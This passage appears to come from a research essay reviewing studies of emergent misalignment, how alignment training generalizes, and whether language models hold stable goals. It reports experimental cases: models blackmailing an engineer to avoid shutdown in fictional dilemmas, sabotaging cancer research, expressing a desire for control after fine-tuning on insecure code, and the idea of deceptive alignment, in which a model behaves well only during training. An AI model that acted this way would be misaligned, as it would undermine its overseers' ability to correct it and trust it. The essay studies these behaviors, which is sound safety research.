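A persona is also different from the internal objective that Hubinger and colleagues describe. These experiments don't show that the model searches for actions that serve a goal. They also involve more than one persona. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature.

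The misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterward. When training and test prompts produced more similar activity, fine-tuning also tended to change that activity in more similar ways. Misalignment may therefore spread between prompts that the model already represents similarly. If so, researchers could forecast where it will be worst without finding a single goal behind it.

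Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The model's misalignment score was 0.1% after 35 steps of training on secure code and 0.5% after the same number of steps on correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment while leaving more of the habit of writing insecure code, which suggests that a model can have both a broad tendency and a separate narrow habit.

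### When alignment training carries over

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The company's interpretability team has turned to more immediate safety work partly because it needs to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

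Whether the training carries over can depend on the data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Added training data | Amount | Misbehavior |
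|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests least, because it was ordinary conversation in which the user faced the difficult choice, while in the tests the AI had to act. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of misaligned behavior. Training on such dilemmas can hide misbehavior that remains in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than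 Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The quality of the advice mattered too. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

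Kutasov and colleagues think teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than only demonstrating it. Their results fit this view, but the researchers measured behavior and say they can't fully explain the mechanism. The advice may have taught the model a principle it applies everywhere, or it may have strengthened a character that appears in many situations.

Some of their results favor the second possibility. In a test involving the sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so a single stable objective would not explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about fictional AIs. Even after training on the constitution, models gave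 different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

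### How far arithmetic can serve as an analogy

Some lessons from arithmetic also apply to research on goals. Finding a representation of the last digit of a sum, or of the location of cheese, doesn't show that the representation always controls the output. A model can have both narrow mechanisms and a mechanism that many situations share, and training on narrow examples can change the shared one.

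The analogy is weaker for new situations. The answer to 731 - 573 is 158 whatever a model saw in training, so we can check whether the model has extended subtraction correctly. In the red-door maze, both objectives are correct extensions of what training rewarded. The designer intended "reach a door", but nothing in the training data favors that objective over the other. The bracket experiment described earlier is a closer comparison, because two rules fit the training data equally well and different networks learned different rules.

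This also makes it harder to forecast a model's goals without looking inside it. Anyone who can subtract can predict most of Llama3-8B's answers to subtraction problems, but we can't predict an AI system's goals from what it ought to do if it has learned to pursue something else. The system may also pursue the wrong goal competently, so its behavior may not look like a mistake.

A unified mechanism is clearly an advantage in arithmetic if it is correct. Having a single goal makes a system's behavior more predictable, but it could also make a mistake more dangerous, because a system with the wrong goal would pursue it wherever it could. A system with many tendencies, each tied to particular contexts, might behave badly in only some situations, but developers would find it harder to know which ones. Some variation with context is also desirable. Although the same subtraction should always give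 the same answer, a good assistant should keep a secret in some circumstances and report it in others.

Hubinger and colleagues warn of deceptive alignment, a further problem for claims about goals that has no counterpart in arithmetic. A deceptively aligned system learns which behavior training rewards and behaves that way only because this serves a different objective of its own. Good behavior in tests would then be poor evidence of its goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as a reason to study internal mechanisms as well as behavior. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.
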